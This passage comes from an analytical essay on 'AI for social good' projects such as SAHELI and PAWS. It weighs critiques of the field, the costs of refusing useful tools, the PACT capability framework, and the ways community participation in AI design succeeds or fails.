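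At Corbett, a woman could walk around a camera but could not have it removed. *Which Humans?* (2025) warns that software that helps decide where foster children live can lead to unsafe decisions if it is designed without caseworkers, foster families and young people. However, a regulator, a court or a partner organisation may be able to stop a system for people who can't stop it themselves. Researchers exposed the fault in Optum's algorithm. People can also leave some services on their own, as a mother does when she hangs up on a recorded message.

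These premises make the conclusion plausible, but proving it would require comparing similar projects that did and did not involve the people affected. The conclusion also doesn't specify how large the harm is. A project could do some avoidable harm because nobody consulted its beneficiaries and still do much more good than harm.

### Political problems and technical answers

More consultation might not answer Green's (2018) objection, in *Data Science as Political Action*, that the field has no serious account of what "good" means. Without one, he argues, the label covers both projects that hold the police to account and projects that help them predict crime. One university centre described a project as a way to counter extremist groups such as ISIS, but the project's only publication classified gang crimes in Los Angeles. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods might well consider that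 work harmful.

Green borrows a distinction from the philosopher André Gorz. People who pursue "reformist reforms" accept an existing system and try to make it work better, while those who pursue "non-reformist reforms" start from what people need and ask what would have to change. American courts, for example, often require defendants to pay for their release before trial. Some reformers would replace payment with an algorithm that predicts who will be rearrested or miss their court date, while others would stop jailing people before trial. The algorithm may be fairer than cash bail, but using it means accepting that courts should detain some people who have not been convicted. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted such algorithms, turned against them in 2020.

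He compares the field's strategy to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step with the largest immediate improvement. A walker in fog who only goes uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill and stay there, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Similarly, SAHELI makes better use of a few dozen callers but does not address why there are so few.

The analogy has a weak point, because a small improvement does net harm only if it makes a larger one less likely. Suppose better targeting of calls is worth 2 units of health and a properly staffed service would be worth 20. The software would then do net harm only if it reduced the chance of getting that service by more than ten percentage points. Green gives reasons to expect such an effect in criminal justice, where an algorithm can make detention seem legitimate and let officials take credit for reform. The trials of SAHELI and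 AI Consult did not measure whether the software delayed larger improvements.

Moore (2019) also makes a more modest demand that is harder to dismiss. In *AI for Not Bad*, written while he worked at an AI institute in Mumbai, he argues that software should be compared with other reforms as well as with the status quo. He proposes that a good project should do at least as well as others that use similar resources, and points out that a non-profit might gain more from replacing its old Windows XP computers than from AI.

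Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, goes further in the interview *AI for Good* (Birhane, 2026). She argues that ending hunger or violence against women requires political will and new institutions, which technology can't supply. She thinks the label "AI for good" mainly helps companies, because it lets them point to their good works and tell critics "you can't criticize us". She would abandon the label, demand evidence of benefit and support small community projects instead.

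Birhane is right that software alone won't end hunger, but many problems are partly technical. In Tanzania, patients waited weeks for someone to read their eye photographs, and AI can shorten that wait without a change of government. A company's motives also don't determine the effect of its product. Screening eyes in India may improve Google's reputation and still save a patient's sight. The reputation matters more if it helps the company avoid regulation elsewhere, a harm that no clinical trial would record. Small projects need evidence too, and Birhane names none in the interview.

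The Berkman Klein Center's *‘AI for Good’ shouldn’t become the new innovation arbitrage* (2025) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, whose non-profit has examined AI products launched without enough testing. She warns that AI for Good initiatives need safeguards against becoming a form of "innovation arbitrage", a term that suggests companies experimenting where they face fewer obstacles. The Center says such initiatives can exploit poor communities as "test grounds for unproven tech".

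A tool meant for rural clinics has to be tested in rural clinics, since a trial in Boston would show little about screening in Tanzania. Testing becomes exploitative if one population takes the risks while another gets the product, or if the developer skips precautions it would have to take at home. Google's work in Thailand does fairly well on the first count, because the company plans to screen a million more people there. AI Consult is harder to judge on the second, because Kenya's regulator decided the tool was outside its remit.

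### What refusal would cost

Refusing a useful system also harms people, and this harm is easy to overlook because nobody records what would have helped them. The Center for Global Development, writing about technology in schools, suggests that society may lose more from good products that nobody creates than from harmful ones. In the Tanzanian trial, patients who needed a specialist were about twice as likely to see one after AI screening as after the usual screening. If hospitals had rejected AI on principle, some of the additional patients who saw a specialist might have lost their sight.

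This argument is strong against refusing a tool that has done well in a trial, but weak as a defence of an untested one. A tool may also benefit one group and harm another. Women lost their privacy because of the cameras at Corbett, though tigers may have benefited.

### Judging a project by what people can do and be

Bondi and colleagues take much of this criticism seriously, though they build such systems themselves. Lily Xu, a joint first author, also led the paper on PAWS's field tests. The researchers argue that the community a system affects should decide whether it is good. Their framework, PACT ("Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies"), uses Amartya Sen's capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also developed.

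In this approach, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. It depends on the person's skills and health, the resources they can get, and whether their surroundings allow them to use both. A new mother who hears a message about calcium gains knowledge, but if her clinic has no calcium tablets, or her family won't let her buy any, she still lacks the capability to take them.

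PACT starts with community members saying which capabilities they want, before anyone assumes that AI is the answer. They then help design the project and judge whether it succeeded. PACT gives special weight to the priorities of the most vulnerable people and to "fertile" functionings, which make others possible. Reading, for example, can help someone find work and gain more control over their life.

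Under PACT, a project is good only if it takes steps towards empowering every member of the affected community. This standard deliberately departs from SAHELI's approach of maximising a total. Read literally, it would rule out almost any service that has to ration help, since some people will go without. A more workable reading is that nobody should lose a basic entitlement in order to raise the total for everyone else.

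Bondi and colleagues turn these ideas into open-ended questions for a research team. They avoid yes-or-no questions because a checklist could become an easy way to claim approval. They want teams to compensate community members for their time and credit those who shape the design. They also want the partners to agree at the start on how the project could end, and to give community representatives the power to end it.

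They distrust voting to settle disagreements, because a majority might approve a polluting factory that ruins life for the few people beside it. They prefer discussion aimed at decisions everyone can reasonably accept. One of their examples is vTaiwan, a public consultation programme that uses the website Pol.is to find common ground between opposing groups.

PACT is least helpful when a community's wishes conflict with the interests of outsiders. If villagers approve of hunting elephants, Bondi and colleagues accept that an anti-poaching project may have to stop. That respects the villagers, but people elsewhere also care whether elephants survive, and the elephants cannot take part in the decision. The framework also does not specify how to measure capabilities, so it would be hard to tell whether a project had expanded them.

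Even developers of AI for social impact have found it difficult to reach the people it affects. Some of them held workshops in Mumbai on AI and tuberculosis, which identified needs that AI researchers would have missed. They list health experts, non-profits, officials, industry and researchers as participants, but not patients.

Floridi and colleagues offer more conventional guidance, consisting of a definition, a set of principles and seven factors that they consider essential for success. As Bondi and colleagues summarise it, the definition covers AI that reduces problems affecting human life or nature, or that enables "socially preferable" developments. It does not specify who decides what is preferable. Floridi and colleagues suggest deploying a system in stages and relaxing its limits only once it has met set criteria, which is useful whoever decides. Germany does this with self-driving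 cars on test routes.

### Being told, being asked and being able to refuse

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to running the project. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked citizens' involvement in public decisions on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She counted informing and consulting people as tokenism, because those in power can still ignore them. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a "right to AI", reports that conventional AI development usually gets no further than those two rungs.

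A hypothetical version of ARMMAN's programme shows the difference.

| Level | What mothers could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn that software helps decide who gets a call | They can't change how it decides |
| Consulted | Ask for calls to go first to women with dangerous pregnancies | Staff can disregard the request |
| Sharing decisions | Vote with staff on whose listening should count most | Staff or other mothers can outvote them |
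| Able to refuse | Keep their records out of the system, or stop the project | They may lose a useful service and get nothing better |

Women in the actual programme can decline the service, but there is no sign that they had a say in how the algorithm ranks them. Mate and colleagues report that women gave written and digital consent to the messages and calls. *Improving the Prediction of Individual Engagement in Recommendations Using Cognitive Models* (2024) explains that ARMMAN owns the data and that its ethics committee approves their use in research. This arrangement is normal for a health programme, and the ethics committee offers some protection.

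A woman who uses a shared forest also can't opt out of a camera there on her own. Only a collective decision could remove it, which raises the question of who speaks for the group.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand collectively refused to share recordings of their language with companies. In 2018 they had recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They didn't want outsiders to shape the future of the language, and they insisted that Māori should build any technology that used the data and be the main people to benefit from it.

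Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on African languages, chose to let anyone use its data. Participants moved freely between collecting data and building models, voted on what their meetings would discuss, and produced translation benchmarks for 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could now profit from this work without giving anything back. People can therefore share every decision inside a project and still lose control of its results, although speakers may also get better translation sooner because the data is open.

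### Why participation can fail

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the term "participation-washing" for involvement that makes a project look fair without changing who benefits. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, which they define as a long partnership that benefits both sides. Much of what AI developers already get from the public is work, such as labelling pictures, correcting errors and helping colleagues cope with a new system, often without pay or credit. Staff who collect data for partner organisations are in a similar position. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking participants for consent, letting them opt out and paying them.

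Paying participants doesn't ensure that the right people attend. Birhane and colleagues observe that those left out are typically the worst-off, who may struggle to read, lack the time or not know the organisers. Picking people at random helps, but if a tenth of residents belong to a marginalised group, a random panel of 12 still has a 28% chance of including none of them. Bondi and colleagues therefore want at least one member from every affected group, but one person among 12 may find it hard to speak up.

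A project can also count as participatory without involving the people it affects. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of participatory AI projects, lists 24 that involved "decision users", a category that can include the staff who act on a system's output. For example, a ranger who tests patrol software is a stakeholder but can't speak for a villager whom the patrol stops.

Villagers may disagree among themselves too. Many men around Corbett liked the cameras because women came home sooner, so a village meeting might have endorsed the cameras. Discussion might not have worked better than a vote, because a woman who goes to the forest to get away from a violent husband is unlikely to say so in front of him. Organisers could talk to women separately, but they would first have to know that women had concerns they weren't raising in public.

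Many consultations also come too late, as when a funder asks for community partners only for the implementation stage. Others have little effect. Sloane and colleagues write that some cities require public workshops before approving a building, but experts may hold the workshop and ignore what people say. Birhane and colleagues describe how British officials in Africa in the 1920s governed through local chiefs and used this appearance of participation to justify colonial power.

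They also argue that participation organised by a company or another private body can't replace democratic government. For instance, rules on when a forest department may photograph people should come from a legislature or a court that can enforce them. An advisory panel that met twice a year could make such rules seem unnecessary.

Participation also becomes harder as a system spreads, because agreement in one place doesn't carry over to the next. More than 800 protected areas use SMART, the software that PAWS's developers hoped to join. If two people spent ten days consulting residents around each one, the work would take 16,000 person-days, or about 70 years for one person. No university group could do that, but each park would need only 20 days of staff time. The workload is therefore a reason to include consultation in each park's budget rather than skip it.

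### Design changes and who they served

Local conditions have changed the design of both SAHELI and PAWS. In ARMMAN's programme, each woman got at most one live call. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) attributes this to scale, since about 200,000 mothers were enrolled at a time and staff could make only 1,000 calls a week. At that rate, calling every mother once would take almost four years.

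The one-call limit changes the mathematics, because the usual Whittle index assumes that staff can phone the same woman again in any later week. Under the limit, a woman who is phoned today can't be phoned next month, when she may need it more, so the planner has to choose when to phone her as well as whether to. A mother whose problem came back would not get a second call.

Rangers at Srepok can cross many rivers only in the dry season, from November to April, so Xu and colleagues made a separate dataset for those months and used it for the field tests. They also divided time into two-month periods instead of three-month ones, to get three periods from each dry season.

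Neither paper names the person who proposed the change. ARMMAN's staff and Srepok's rangers most likely supplied the underlying facts, because the staff knew how many calls they could make and the rangers knew which rivers they could cross. The papers report no role for mothers or villagers.

Xu and colleagues write that PAWS's penalty for uncertain predictions came from the insight that rangers have an incentive to patrol where they are more certain of finding snares. The penalty thus built rangers' interests into the plan.

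Partners also catch faults. Verma and colleagues say that ARMMAN had to be as involved as the researchers in checking SAHELI's output during testing, and that the problems they found led to better documentation and clearer test goals. Tech Policy Press' *‘AI for Good’ Partnerships Can Make AI Better* argues that such organisations have rare expertise in using AI where stakes are high and profits low, and should help write the terms of a partnership.

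But a partner's knowledge of its beneficiaries is second-hand. According to *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024), ARMMAN expects calls to help women with a risk score of 2 or 3 the most, but warns that those with a score of 3 may lack the means to follow the advice. Listening records alone would not show this. The mothers themselves could say what they lack and whether a call could help them get it.

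### Whether participation improves results

There seems to be little evidence on whether involving the people affected leads to better outcomes. *Participatory AI* (2025) presents five case studies but describes their purpose as "analytical rather than empirical". Mushkani and colleagues draw on nine more. Case studies can show that participation changed a design, but not whether the change helped. *Co-Producing AI* reports that involving frontline users can improve how well people perform a task, but that most participatory efforts are limited in scope.

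Research on local expertise comes closer to such a comparison. In north-eastern China, Gurumurthy and colleagues found that a model using local experts' knowledge of poaching did better on stored data than one that left out part of that knowledge. Rangers tested the weaker model in the field. They chose two routes through rarely patrolled areas that the model rated as risky, and found 22 snares in two days. Over the next few months, 34 patrols lasting about 97 hours in total found only seven. Rangers attributed the drop to China's tougher line on poaching that year. There were no comparison patrols, so the field tests don't show what the experts' knowledge added. The experts were also not the people whom patrols might stop.

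Birhane and colleagues suggest that the evidence is limited partly because the benefits of participation, such as confidence, skills and social ties, are gradual and hard to measure. This explanation is plausible for a community that builds its own language tools, but less convincing for a health programme, where participation should eventually affect who gets help and how they fare.

Some people would want participation even if it made no difference to health. Mushkani and colleagues argue that, in a democracy, decisions that affect the public should include the people affected. Poor trial results would not refute this argument, but they would matter to a programme deciding whether to spend its money on a mothers' panel or another caller.

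A programme like ARMMAN's could test whether participation changes outcomes. Panels of mothers would decide whose listening should count most in half of its districts, chosen at random, and staff would decide in the rest. The number of calls per woman would be the same in both. Choosing a measure of success would be difficult. If the mothers moved calls to women with dangerous pregnancies, total listening might fall, and participation would seem to have failed by the staff's standard even though it had achieved what the mothers wanted. Mothers and staff would have to agree before the trial on outcomes they both cared about, such as whether women with warning signs reached a hospital in time.
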